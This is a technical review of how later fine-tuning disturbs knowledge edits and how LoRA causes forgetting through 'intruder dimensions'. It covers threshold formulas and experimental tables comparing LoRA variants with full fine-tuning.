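Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile than MEMIT's, even though AlphaEdit stores them in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. If separate directions protect behaviors from one another, these edits should be hard to disturb. In the most dramatic case, GPT2-XL with 100 zsRE edits, full fine-tuning changed edit success from 80.0% to 81.2% for MEMIT and from 97.2% to 18.0% for AlphaEdit.

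The AlphaEdit figure needs some caution, because all three scores for this model equal those of an unedited GPT2-XL after full fine-tuning. Either fine-tuning removed every trace of the edits or someone evaluated the wrong model. With 1,000 edits, success also collapsed, from 93.1% to 24.7%, but those scores differ from the unedited model's, so the collapse is probably real.

Whether AlphaEdit is more fragile in general is another matter. The CounterFact results for 100 edits allow the cleanest comparison, since both methods started at or near 100%:

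| Model | Fine-tuning | MEMIT, before and after | AlphaEdit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | LoRA | 100, 100 | 100, 99 |
| GPT-J | Full | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| GPT2-XL | LoRA | 97, 83 | 100, 96 |
| GPT2-XL | Full | 97, 97 | 100, 19 |
| Llama 2 | LoRA | 100, 94 | 100, 66 |
| Llama 2 | Full | 100, 47 | 100, 48 |

AlphaEdit's edits did far worse in two of the six cases and better in one, LoRA on GPT2-XL. In the other three, the methods did about equally well. So placing an edit in unused directions does not make it safe, but the evidence that this makes it fragile comes from particular combinations of model and fine-tuning method.

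Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates on directions the model is sensitive to, and that edits outside those directions are prone to shrink or rotate. This explanation is incomplete, because fine-tuning that works mainly in other directions should leave alone the weights that hold the edit. Weight decay does shrink those weights under full fine-tuning, but slowly. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a common decay setting of 0.01, three passes over the data (about 8,000 steps) would shrink a weight by 0.4%.

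A better explanation may lie in the key of the edited fact, which usually has a component in the directions that other text uses as well as one in the unused directions. Suppose $e_1$ is a heavily used direction, $e_2$ is an unused one, and the key is $k = 0.8e_1 + 0.6e_2$. The edit has to move the output by 3 along some direction $a$. AlphaEdit may use only $e_2$, so its update is $5ae_2^\top$, which contributes $5 \times 0.6 = 3$. Now let fine-tuning add $-3.75ae_1^\top$. The two updates have perpendicular input directions, and the second is smaller, yet the output for the edited fact becomes

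$$5a \times 0.6 - 3.75a \times 0.8 = 0$$

relative to the original. The edit is still in the weights in full, and its effect has gone.

AlphaEdit guarantees that the edit doesn't change the outputs for old keys, because those keys have no component along $e_2$. It can't stop later updates along $e_1$ from changing the output for the new key, which has a component along $e_1$. To protect the edit, the later update would have to map the new key to zero.

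The restriction also makes the output more sensitive to changes in the key, because AlphaEdit's edit has a strength of 5. An unrestricted edit could act along $k$ itself and would need a strength of 3. If fine-tuning in an earlier layer shifts the key by 0.1 along $e_2$, the output moves by 0.5 with AlphaEdit and would move by at most 0.3 with the unrestricted edit. This sensitivity might explain some of AlphaEdit's losses, but MEMIT also favors seldom-used directions, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wen and Zhang tested the idea.

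Cheng and colleagues compared directions in the models' activations and found that the shift caused by fine-tuning was nearly orthogonal to the shift caused by editing. They take this as part of the reason that edits disappear. But unrelated shifts in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and an orthogonal shift does not by itself undo the edit's shift. It can still change the answer by raising the score of a competing word, so "Intel" can overtake "Apple" while everything the edit added remains in place.

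## New dominant directions in LoRA-tuned weights

After ordinary fine-tuning, unlike after a knowledge edit, researchers have to search for the part of the update that causes the damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue that much of LoRA's forgetting comes from intruder dimensions, which are strong singular vectors in the LoRA-tuned matrices that resemble none of the original singular vectors.

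### Finding an intruder

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the output singular vectors of the original matrix $W_0$, and $y_j$ the $j$-th strongest output singular vector of the tuned matrix. Then $y_j$ is an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i |\cos(y_j, x_i)| < \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold such as 0.5. The absolute value is necessary because reversing both vectors of a singular pair leaves the matrix unchanged. The original definition omits it, but Xie and Alanwar include it.

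The detection algorithm decomposes the original and tuned matrices and takes the $k$ strongest singular vectors of the tuned one. It compares each of them with every original singular vector, including the weakest, and counts those whose similarity to every original vector is below the threshold. The model's total is the sum of the counts for all its matrices. Shuttleworth and colleagues mostly used $k = 10$ and tried a wide range of thresholds.

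Because the comparison includes weak original vectors, an old direction that fine-tuning has merely strengthened does not count as an intruder. An intruder is a new mixture of old directions. When the original vectors span the whole output space, the squared cosines between them and $y_j$ add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos^2(y_j, x_i) = 1.$$

If every cosine is below 0.5, each square is below 0.25, so the mixture must contain at least five original directions. Suppose the original vectors are the axes of a 16-dimensional space. A vector with 1/4 in every position has length 1 and a cosine of 0.25 with each axis, so it is an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine between a random vector and any axis is typically about 0.06.

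### Where intruders appear

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had tuned on code or mathematics, and four LLaMA-7B models tuned on Alpaca. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model used for classification, on six tasks.

LoRA-tuned Llama 2 models had intruders up to at least rank 256, and LoRA-tuned RoBERTa models consistently had them up to rank 16. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest singular vectors, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none, and its singular vectors resembled those of the fully fine-tuned model. LoRA can therefore avoid intruders at a high enough rank.

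The number of intruders also depends on the pretrained model. At rank 256, Xie and Alanwar found them in 91% of Mistral-7B's adapted layers but in none of OLMo-2-7B's.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also found intruder dimensions in models tuned with the LoRA variants AdaLoRA, LoRA+, PiSSA and VeRA on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. PiSSA had many, possibly because it starts its adapters from the strongest singular vectors of the original matrix and so changes those directly. At rank 64 the variants tended to have very few. The researchers did not test DoRA.

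The methods differ less clearly lower in the spectrum. When Shuttleworth and colleagues examined all the singular vectors at a threshold of 0.5, LoRA usually still had more intruders. But on some RoBERTa tasks, full fine-tuning had more intruders than rank-1 LoRA among the weakest fifth of the vectors. On Llama 2 tuned on code instructions, the two methods looked much the same across the whole spectrum. The researchers attribute this to the large shift from ordinary language to code. Full fine-tuning on these code instructions lost far more general ability than LoRA, so substantial forgetting evidently doesn't require a new direction among the ten strongest.

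### What makes intruders more common

An intruder develops gradually. In one matrix that Shuttleworth and colleagues followed through training, the intruder's singular value kept growing, which moved it up the ranking, while its direction changed. More training data produced more intruders at rank 8, but at rank 1 the number settled at a similar level regardless of the amount of data. Five random seeds gave nearly the same counts.

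The learning rate matters more. In a sweep with rank-8 LoRA on MNLI, higher rates produced more intruders, although all the models reached similar accuracy after five passes through the data. Models trained at rates below those in the sweep learned more slowly and had difficulty reaching the best accuracy.

The number of intruders also depends on LoRA's $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2r$, RoBERTa models at rank 64 had few or none. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8 for every rank, even high-rank models had many, and they forgot more at similar task accuracy. Their updates were also concentrated in fewer directions. On MNLI, an adapter of rank 768 had an effective rank above 100 with $\alpha = 2r$ but below 50 with $\alpha = 8$. A high rank therefore does not prevent intruders or forgetting if training uses only a small part of that rank.

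Intruders may arise partly because LoRA trains two matrices and multiplies them. If both $B$ and $A$ become stronger in one direction than in others, multiplying them can magnify the difference. For example, if each has singular values of 3 and 1 and their directions line up, the product has singular values of 9 and 1. To test this, Shuttleworth and colleagues gave $A$ equal singular values, froze it and trained only $B$. The number of strong intruders fell sharply.

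The comparison between ranks is harder to interpret because the learning rate changed with the rank. In the RoBERTa runs with $\alpha = 2r$, Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate at 0.0024, so the learning rate was $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ at rank 1, $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ at rank 8 and about $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ at rank 64. This gives all ranks a similar initial effect on the training data, but the 64-fold difference in learning rate could also explain some of the decline in intruders at higher ranks.

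### Forgetting at equal task accuracy

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa by how well the model still predicted hidden words in a sample of its pretraining text. LoRA with $\alpha = 2r$ led to less forgetting than full fine-tuning on all six tasks. It matched full fine-tuning's task accuracy to within about a percentage point on four of them, and less closely on the two common-sense tasks. On WinoGrande, for example, full fine-tuning scored 65.8% and LoRA scored between 62.1% and 65.5%, depending on the rank.

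LoRA's advantage therefore can't be due only to weaker learning, at least on the four closely matched tasks. But full fine-tuning used only one learning rate, $10^{-5}$, and a lower one might have preserved more, as it did in the sweeps by Liu and colleagues.

LoRA can also lose its advantage over full fine-tuning when its learning rate is too high. In the MNLI sweep, rank-8 LoRA at high learning rates had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than the full fine-tuning baseline, at about the same task accuracy. Forgetting kept growing during training even after accuracy had stopped improving.

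Across the runs and checkpoints of this sweep, the number of intruders and forgetting had a Spearman correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. On Llama 2, the correlation was 0.59. Neither model showed a statistically significant correlation between the number of intruders and task accuracy.

The correlation of 0.97 doesn't establish that intruders cause forgetting. Higher learning rates and longer training tend to enlarge the whole update, which could increase both the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting. The published p-values also imply only 15 measurements for RoBERTa and 30 for Llama 2, and many of these came from different stages of the same runs, so they were not independent.

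Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing the model with fewer intruders when two models do equally well on the new task. That advice works for comparing LoRA runs, but it can fail when comparing different methods. In the six RoBERTa comparisons, it would have favored full fine-tuning, which had almost no intruders but caused more forgetting.

Effective rank also did not explain the differences in forgetting. On MNLI, full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400, far higher than LoRA's at low ranks, yet it caused more forgetting. Within LoRA, however, the more concentrated updates produced by $\alpha = 8$, which had a lower effective rank, were associated with more forgetting.

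### Shrinking the intruders

To test for a cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues altered finished LoRA models. In each matrix that had an intruder, they took the strongest one, with singular value $\sigma_i$ and singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, and rescaled it:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, at $\lambda = 0.3$ the intruder dimension keeps 30% of its strength, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is removed. The models were not retrained afterward.

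In the best-known result, from Llama 2 tuned on mathematics at rank 256, setting $\lambda = 0.3$ reduced the rise in loss on pretraining-like text by 33.3% and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%. The table shows the percentage change in task accuracy and in forgetting for all six Llama 2 models.

| Training data | Rank | Accuracy, $\lambda = 0.3$ | Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.3$ | Accuracy, $\lambda = 0.7$ | Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.7$ |
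|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 16 | −15.0 | −46.5 | −2.7 | −28.2 |
| Math | 64 | −5.8 | −29.1 | +0.3 | −14.2 |
| Math | 256 | −0.1 | −33.3 | +0.5 | −15.5 |
| Code | 16 | −1.6 | −37.5 | −0.1 | −13.2 |
| Code | 64 | −5.0 | −12.7 | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Code | 256 | −4.3 | −12.8 | −0.9 | −7.0 |

The rank-256 math model was unusually favorable. At the same setting, the rank-16 math model lost 15% of its accuracy, so its intruders also encoded part of what it had learned. Milder shrinking, at $\lambda = 0.7$, was more dependable. It reduced forgetting in all six models, and none lost more than 2.7% of its accuracy.

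Results on RoBERTa also varied by task. With rank-8 LoRA on the duplicate-question task QQP, setting $\lambda = 0.7$ removed 33.2% of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. On MNLI at the same rank, it removed 14.5%. Strengthening the intruders above their trained level increased forgetting, but strengthening them by 50% changed task accuracy little.

As a control on RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank an original singular vector with about the same singular value as the intruder. Forgetting increased, and task accuracy fell further than when they shrank the intruder, so weakening a strong direction does not always help the model. But the control does not compare the intruder with the rest of the update. When Kim and colleagues halved entire updates, lost refusals partly returned, so shrinking another part of $\Delta W$ by the same amount might also reduce forgetting. Shrinking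 the intruder shows that intruders contribute to forgetting, but not that they do more harm for their size than other parts of the update.

The paper's abstract describes LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" to the intruders, which is stronger than these figures support. In the rank-1 models, the update to each matrix has only one direction, so reducing the top intruders to a tenth of their strength should have removed most of the update wherever there was an intruder. On MNLI, this removed only 13.3% of the forgetting and reduced task accuracy by 18.7%. On QQP, it removed 35.5% of the forgetting.

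One reason is that some matrices had no intruder and kept their whole update. Another follows from the formula for the intruder's singular value:

$$\sigma_i = u_i^\top W_0 v_i + u_i^\top \Delta W v_i.$$

The first term comes from the original matrix and the second from fine-tuning. Shrinking the intruder dimension shrinks both terms, so it can damage old abilities while removing the new interference. This may be why forgetting in the rank-1 MNLI model fell slightly less at $\lambda = 0.1$ than at $\lambda = 0.3$. In their experiments on recall, Palit and colleagues instead subtracted part of $\Delta W$, which avoids this side effect.

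The number of intruders in a layer also may not reflect their strength. *VeFA* (2025) examined LoRA-tuned versions of RoBERTa-large and found that a moderate number of intruders in a layer could together carry a lot of the update's energy, while many could carry little. The intervention changes only the strongest intruder in each matrix, so at higher ranks it may leave several others in place.

### Six tasks in a row

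If each round of fine-tuning adds intruders, repeated rounds may do more damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in succession: MNLI, QQP, film-review sentiment, social common sense, WinoGrande and fact checking. After each task, they merged the LoRA adapter into the weights and started a new one. After $T$ tasks, the matrix was

$$W_T = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{T} B_tA_t.$$

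Each adapter has a rank of at most $r$, but the combined update from $T$ adapters can have a rank of up to $rT$. Merging an adapter also makes it part of the starting weights for the next task. Ordinary training does not prevent the new adapter from changing the directions that earlier tasks depend on.

All the models did about equally well on MNLI at first. As training continued, LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each new task added intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, while the fully fine-tuned model kept most of its original singular vectors. High-rank LoRA also forgot much more with $\alpha = 8$ than with $\alpha = 2r$.

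Before testing an old task, Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained its classification head, the final layer that turns the model's activations into a label, so an outdated head can't explain the drop in performance. The activations had become less useful for the old tasks, which suggests that fine-tuning did more than override the model's output.

Accumulating intruders could explain these results, but so could the learning rates. If the sequence used the same rates as the single-task runs, rank-1 LoRA had the highest rate and full fine-tuning the lowest, which matches the order of how much the models forgot. The evidence that intruders cause forgetting comes from models tuned on one task. A stronger test would shrink the intruders before each new task and measure whether the model performed better on earlier tasks as a result.

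*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* reports the opposite result, which shows how much the settings can matter. Besides its BERT experiment, the paper trained RoBERTa-base on four tasks in a row. Full fine-tuning lost 24.2% on earlier tasks and LoRA only 1.7%, but LoRA's final average accuracy was lower (59.3% against 64.8%). Both methods used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues' rule gives rank-8 LoRA a rate 7.5 times higher.

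At that low rate, LoRA may have changed the model very little. In a separate BERT experiment in the same paper, training only the classification head led to 3.1% forgetting, close to LoRA's 2.6%. When the sequence grew to six tasks, LoRA's forgetting averaged 5.6%, but accuracy on the paraphrase task MRPC fell by about 36 points.

### Larger models and refusals

Results from a small model that assigns labels are weak evidence about chat models, which write free text. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already compared the methods on five chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on eight tasks in a row, including science questions, meeting summaries, code completion and arithmetic, with 5,000 examples per task. The table shows the average change in score on earlier tasks, from just after the model learned each one to the end of the sequence, and the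 final average score on all eight.

| Model | Change, full | Change, LoRA | Final score, full | Final score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −8.3 | −45.7 | 48.7 | 12.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | −7.0 | −36.5 | 49.9 | 28.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | −8.4 | −23.7 | 49.2 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | −5.9 | −28.4 | 51.7 | 31.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | −15.4 | −9.0 | 43.4 | 43.8 |

LoRA lost more of the earlier tasks in four of the five models, so the RoBERTa result extends beyond small encoders. It isn't universal, since Baichuan2 showed the reverse. Wang and colleagues did not look for intruders, so their results do not show why LoRA did worse.

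LoRA can preserve general abilities from pretraining better than full fine-tuning even when it loses newly learned tasks faster. On six benchmarks outside the training sequence, LoRA lost less than full fine-tuning on average in three of the five models. Llama-2-13B-Chat lost 7.8 points with LoRA and 13.3 with full fine-tuning, although LoRA had lost far more of the newly learned tasks.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested neither edited facts nor refusals. Their Llama 2 models started from the base version, which had no safety training to lose, and RoBERTa does not hold conversations. Wang and colleagues ran a small safety test with 178 instructions related to hate speech. GPT-4 rated most of the two Llama-2 chat models' answers about as safe after training on the task sequence as before. But most of the training tasks had narrow answer formats, unlike the open-ended instruction data that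 weakened refusals in other experiments.

Nobody has shown whether shrinking intruder dimensions would restore refusals that LoRA training has weakened. Researchers could test this by applying the same rescaling to a chat model tuned on Alpaca, then measuring how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests. As a control, they could shrink another part of the update by the same amount.

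## The update strength at which forgetting begins

Shrinking an intruder dimension after training can undo some of its damage, but developers would rather know how strong an update can get before an intruder appears. Xie and Alanwar derived a formula for this threshold. It uses the singular values of the original matrix and the strength of the update's strongest direction, so developers can calculate most of it before fine-tuning.

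### When an added direction takes over

Suppose fine-tuning adds $\theta ab^\top$ to a square $n$ by $n$ matrix $W_0$, where $a$ and $b$ are directions of length 1 and $\theta$ is the strength of the addition. If the sum has a singular value $\lambda$ with output vector $y$ and input vector $x$, then

$$(W_0+\theta ab^\top)\,x=\lambda y,\qquad (W_0+\theta ab^\top)^\top y=\lambda x.$$

Let $p=b^\top x$ and $q=a^\top y$ measure how far the new vectors lie along the added directions. For each old singular value $\sigma_i$, the equations become

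$$\sigma_i x_i+\theta p\,a_i=\lambda y_i,\qquad \sigma_i y_i+\theta q\,b_i=\lambda x_i,$$

where $a_i$ and $y_i$ are components along the $i$-th old output direction, and $b_i$ and $x_i$ are components along the $i$-th old input direction. Eliminating $x_i$ gives

$$y_i=\theta\,\frac{\lambda p\,a_i+\sigma_i q\,b_i}{\lambda^2-\sigma_i^2}.$$

The next step is to multiply by $a_i$ and add over all $i$, which turns the left side into $q$. If the added directions have no special relation to the old ones, each $a_i^2$ is about $1/n$. The products $a_ib_i$ are positive about as often as negative, so they nearly cancel. This leaves $q=\theta p\,\varphi(\lambda)$, with

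$$\varphi(\lambda)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{\lambda^2-\sigma_i^2}.$$

The same steps for $x$ give $p=\theta q\,\varphi(\lambda)$, and combining the two results gives

$$\varphi(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\theta}.$$

Above the largest old singular value $\sigma_1$, $\varphi$ falls steadily toward zero as $\lambda$ grows. The equation therefore has a solution there only if $1/\theta$ is below the value of $\varphi$ at the top edge of the spectrum, which means $\theta$ must exceed the critical strength $\bar\theta=1/\varphi(\text{edge})$. The addition then creates a new largest singular value. If it is weaker, it blends into the existing directions.

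Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved this for large random matrices. One of their examples is a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. If the matrix is square and scaled so that its singular values lie between 0 and 2, the critical strength is 1. When the added direction has a strength $\theta$ above 1, the new singular value is $\theta+1/\theta$, and the squared cosine between the new singular vector and the added direction is $1-1/\theta^2$.

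| Strength of the addition | Largest singular value | Cosine with the added direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.87 |

An addition of strength 1.5 becomes the top direction even though the old matrix has a direction of strength 2. Comparing the addition with the largest old singular value, as Shuttleworth and colleagues did in a toy explanation, would therefore put the threshold too high in this example.

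Some matrices have no threshold. If every old singular value is 1, then $\varphi(\lambda)=\lambda/(\lambda^2-1)$, which grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1. An addition of strength 1.5 gives a new singular value of 2, and one of strength 0.1 gives 1.05, still above the old ones. The threshold depends on both the largest singular value and how quickly the density of singular values falls off near it.

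### The threshold for each matrix

Real weight matrices are often rectangular. If $c$ is the shorter side divided by the longer one, the critical strength becomes

$$\bar\theta=D(z_0)^{-1/2},\qquad D(z)=\varphi(z)\Big[c\,\varphi(z)+\frac{1-c}{z}\Big],$$

where $\varphi$ averages over all the singular values and $z_0$ is a point just above $\sigma_1$. For a square matrix, $c=1$ and the formula reduces to $1/\varphi(z_0)$. Xie and Alanwar multiply the trained update by a number $s$, so that $s=1$ is the strength the adapter has after training. An intruder should appear at

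$$s^*=\frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is LoRA's scaling factor $\alpha/r$, and $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of the trained product $BA$. For example, if $\bar\theta=1.2$, $\gamma=2$ and $\sigma_1(BA)=0.3$, the trained update has strength 0.6 and $s^*=2$, so the update would have to double before an intruder appeared. If $s^*$ is below 1, the trained matrix should already have an intruder.

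The point $z_0$ can't lie exactly at $\sigma_1$, because in a matrix of finite size the term for $\sigma_1$ becomes infinite there and the formula would give a threshold of zero. Any generic addition raises the largest singular value slightly, but the corresponding vector is still mostly the old top direction, so it isn't an intruder. Xie and Alanwar describe $z_0$ as a declared choice, not a fitted parameter. Moving it from 0.01% to 3% above $\sigma_1$ typically changed the threshold by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the five decoder-style language models that don't use mixture-of-experts. That is more than the factor of two within which they count a prediction as correct.

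### The test on 18 adapters

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 LoRA adapters on seven models at ranks 16 and 256, mostly on math problems. The models included Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mamba, which has no attention mechanism. For each of 9,840 adapted matrices, which they call layers, they scaled the update to 25 strengths and recorded the strength at which the first intruder appeared.

Averaged over 18 adapters, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices, with individual adapters ranging from 70% to 99%. Pooling all the matrices would give a higher figure, because nearly two thirds of them belong to two adapters for OLMoE, a model with many small expert networks, where the formula came that close for 98% and 99% of matrices. The average for the other 16 adapters was 80%.

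A single constant per adapter does just as well by this measure. Using the adapter's median measured threshold for every matrix was right for 83% of them, because thresholds within an adapter tend to be close together. But finding that constant requires measuring the thresholds first, and it doesn't show which matrices are most at risk. The formula's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured thresholds. Given one matrix with intruders at the trained strength and one without, the formula would correctly distinguish them about 89% of the time.

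The simpler rule based on the largest singular value was right for fewer matrices (71%) but ranked them slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72. Much of the formula's error came from matrices with a few unusually large singular values. When Xie and Alanwar ignored those outliers, the average rank correlation rose to 0.90. Taking the geometric mean of the two versions put 98% of predictions within a factor of two. They chose this combination after seeing their results, but it was also right for 99.7% of matrices in six adapters that other people had trained.

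Intruders usually appeared at a lower strength than the original formula predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Trained updates don't point in random directions, and an adapter with many strong directions has many chances for one to cross the threshold. Correcting for both effects removed most of the error.

### Where perplexity starts to rise

To relate thresholds to forgetting, Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so a value of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. For each of 16 adapters, they found the strength at which perplexity first exceeded 1.5 times its original value. This strength had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median threshold and was typically 1.4 times that threshold.

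This comparison used measured thresholds, not predicted ones, so the 0.86 doesn't test the formula directly. It is also partly a result of the units, because the threshold and the point where perplexity rises are both multiples of the adapter's trained strength. If one adapter is twice as strong as another but otherwise identical, both values will be half as high, even if intruders do no harm.

In one of the sharpest rises, a rank-256 adapter on Llama had a perplexity of 7.2 at its trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. The strength at which perplexity rose varied more in a second batch of runs with additional models and settings, from 0.28 to 2.97 times the median threshold. In some models, therefore, perplexity rose well before a typical matrix had an intruder.

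### The same norm in different matrices

A better test holds the size of the update fixed. Xie and Alanwar applied an adapter's update only to the matrices above their predicted thresholds, then only to those below, with the same total Frobenius norm each time. Mistral's perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 with the update to the matrices above threshold, but only to 39 with the update to those below.

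However, the groups were very different sizes. Of Mistral's 224 adapted matrices, 221 were above threshold at the strength used, so the other condition put the whole norm into three matrices and left the rest of the model intact. This may limit how far perplexity could rise. Xie and Alanwar argue that the matching understates the true contrast, because it pushes some matrices in the low group past their own thresholds. Either way, the large ratio doesn't isolate the effect of crossing a threshold.

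On Qwen, the matrices were split 143 to 53. Perplexity rose by 4.20 when the update went into the matrices above the threshold and by 2.69 when it went into those below, a ratio of about 1.6. On Llama the ratio was about 1.5. These less extreme results suggest that the location of an update affects forgetting at a fixed norm, but that updating matrices below the threshold can also cause a good deal of it.

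### Concentration and alignment

To find out what produces an intruder, Xie and Alanwar also added artificial updates to about 24 Qwen matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of twice the critical strength. Concentrated updates put all their energy into one direction, while diffuse updates divided it among 16.

| Energy | Position relative to the original matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Unrelated to old directions | Intruder in every matrix, at half the full strength |
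| Diffuse | Unrelated to old directions | Intruder at about three times that strength |
| Concentrated | Along the strongest old directions | No intruder |
| Diffuse | Along the strongest old directions | No intruder |
| Concentrated | Along weaker old directions | New large singular value, but no intruder |

The formula predicts the first result exactly, since halving twice the critical strength gives the critical strength. Splitting the energy among 16 directions divides each direction's strength by $\sqrt{16}=4$, so an intruder should need four times the scaling. It appeared at slightly less than that because the 16 directions act together.

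An update along an old direction can become very strong without creating an intruder, because the resulting vector still resembles the old one. Such an update could still do harm, since Shuttleworth and colleagues had found that changing a strong original direction could increase forgetting. The experiment counted intruders but did not report perplexity, so its results explain how intruders form but don't show which of the five updates does the least damage.

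### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Full fine-tuning spread its energy over hundreds of directions (about 385 in Qwen and 345 in Llama), so no single direction became strong enough to dominate. After excluding the part of the update along the strongest old directions, Xie and Alanwar found that the strongest remaining direction typically had only 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. All 420 matrices were below their thresholds, and almost none had an intruder.

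Xie and Alanwar attribute the contrast with LoRA to this spread, saying that LoRA concentrated comparable energy into fewer directions. Their own figures suggest that the full fine-tuning updates were also small. If the energy in Qwen were spread evenly over 385 directions, each with 0.5% of the critical strength, the total norm would be

$$\sqrt{385}\times0.005\,\bar\theta\approx0.1\,\bar\theta.$$

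Even if an update of that size were concentrated in one direction, it would be ten times too weak to create an intruder. The estimate is rough because the 0.5% leaves out part of the update, but it means that the update's spread across many directions may not be the whole explanation. A higher learning rate could make a full fine-tuning update much larger.

### Spread without fewer intruders

DoRA's column rescaling can spread an update over more directions than LoRA allows. Chang, Xue and colleagues measured this in DeBERTaV3-base, a small language model, using the entropy of the updates' squared singular values (*Calibrating and Rotating*, 2025). Full fine-tuning's updates were the most evenly spread, DoRA's were nearly as even, and LoRA's were clearly more concentrated.

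The order of the methods can change with the kind of training. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard math problems with reinforcement learning and found that DoRA's updates were more spread out than those of full fine-tuning. LoRA barely used the extra capacity of higher ranks, with an average effective rank of 4.7 at rank 8, 13.8 at rank 64 and 18.0 at rank 256. The rank-256 run also failed to learn, reaching 2.3% accuracy compared with 78.1% at rank 8. The paper did not measure forgetting.

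A more even spread doesn't necessarily prevent intruders. Xie and Alanwar trained Mistral on math with several methods and settings and recorded the share of matrices that had an intruder at the trained strength:

| Method | Rank | Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 49% |
| LoRA | 64 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 66% |
| DoRA | 64 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 64% |
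| rsLoRA | 64 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 96% |
| LoRA | 256 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 3% |
| LoRA | 256 | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 27% |
| LoRA | 256 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 91% |
| LoRA | 256 | $8\times10^{-4}$ | 100% |

DoRA had almost as many intruders as LoRA, and perplexity began to rise at similar strengths, 1.68 times the trained strength for DoRA and 1.61 times for LoRA. One possible reason is that many weak directions can raise the entropy, while an intruder depends on the strongest direction. Suppose an update has 16 equally strong directions, and rescaling moves a tenth of its energy into 1,000 weak ones. The effective rank, calculated from the entropy, rises from 16 to about 33, but each of the original 16 directions loses only about 5% of its strength.

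The increase with rsLoRA comes from its scaling factor. Xie and Alanwar set $\alpha=2r$, so at rank 64 the factor $\alpha/\sqrt r$ is eight times as large as $\alpha/r$, and they did not lower the learning rate to compensate. At that rank, about 1% of Qwen's matrices had an intruder with LoRA or DoRA, compared with 66% with rsLoRA. Since rsLoRA can produce the same updates as LoRA, a lower learning rate might remove most of the difference.

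Xie and Alanwar found more intruders as rank increased, while Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer at high ranks in RoBERTa. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate constant and Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered it as the rank increased. The learning rate had the larger effect on Mistral. Raising it fourfold at rank 256 increased the share from 3% to 91%, while raising the rank 32-fold increased the share from 49% to 91%.

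A difference in learning rate can also be mistaken for an effect of rank when researchers compare forgetting directly. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, LoRA caused more forgetting at rank 64 than at rank 256. This was mainly because rank 256 failed to train at the highest learning rate, so its result came from a run with a lower one.

### Capping the update or halving the learning rate

The threshold formula suggests reducing forgetting by lowering $\alpha$ in each matrix until its update should end at 70% of the critical strength. This requires one earlier training run to estimate how strong the update will become. Xie and Alanwar tried this on the rank-256 Mistral adapter and compared it with halving the learning rate for every matrix.

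| Training | Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity | GSM8K accuracy | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 4.71 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Capped updates | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

The original model scored 62.6% on HellaSwag, so the cap recovered about half of the lost accuracy without harming math performance. Halving the learning rate did at least as well on every measure, and lowering $\alpha$ uniformly did too, within experimental noise. The benefit therefore came mostly from a weaker update overall, not from choosing a separate limit for each matrix.

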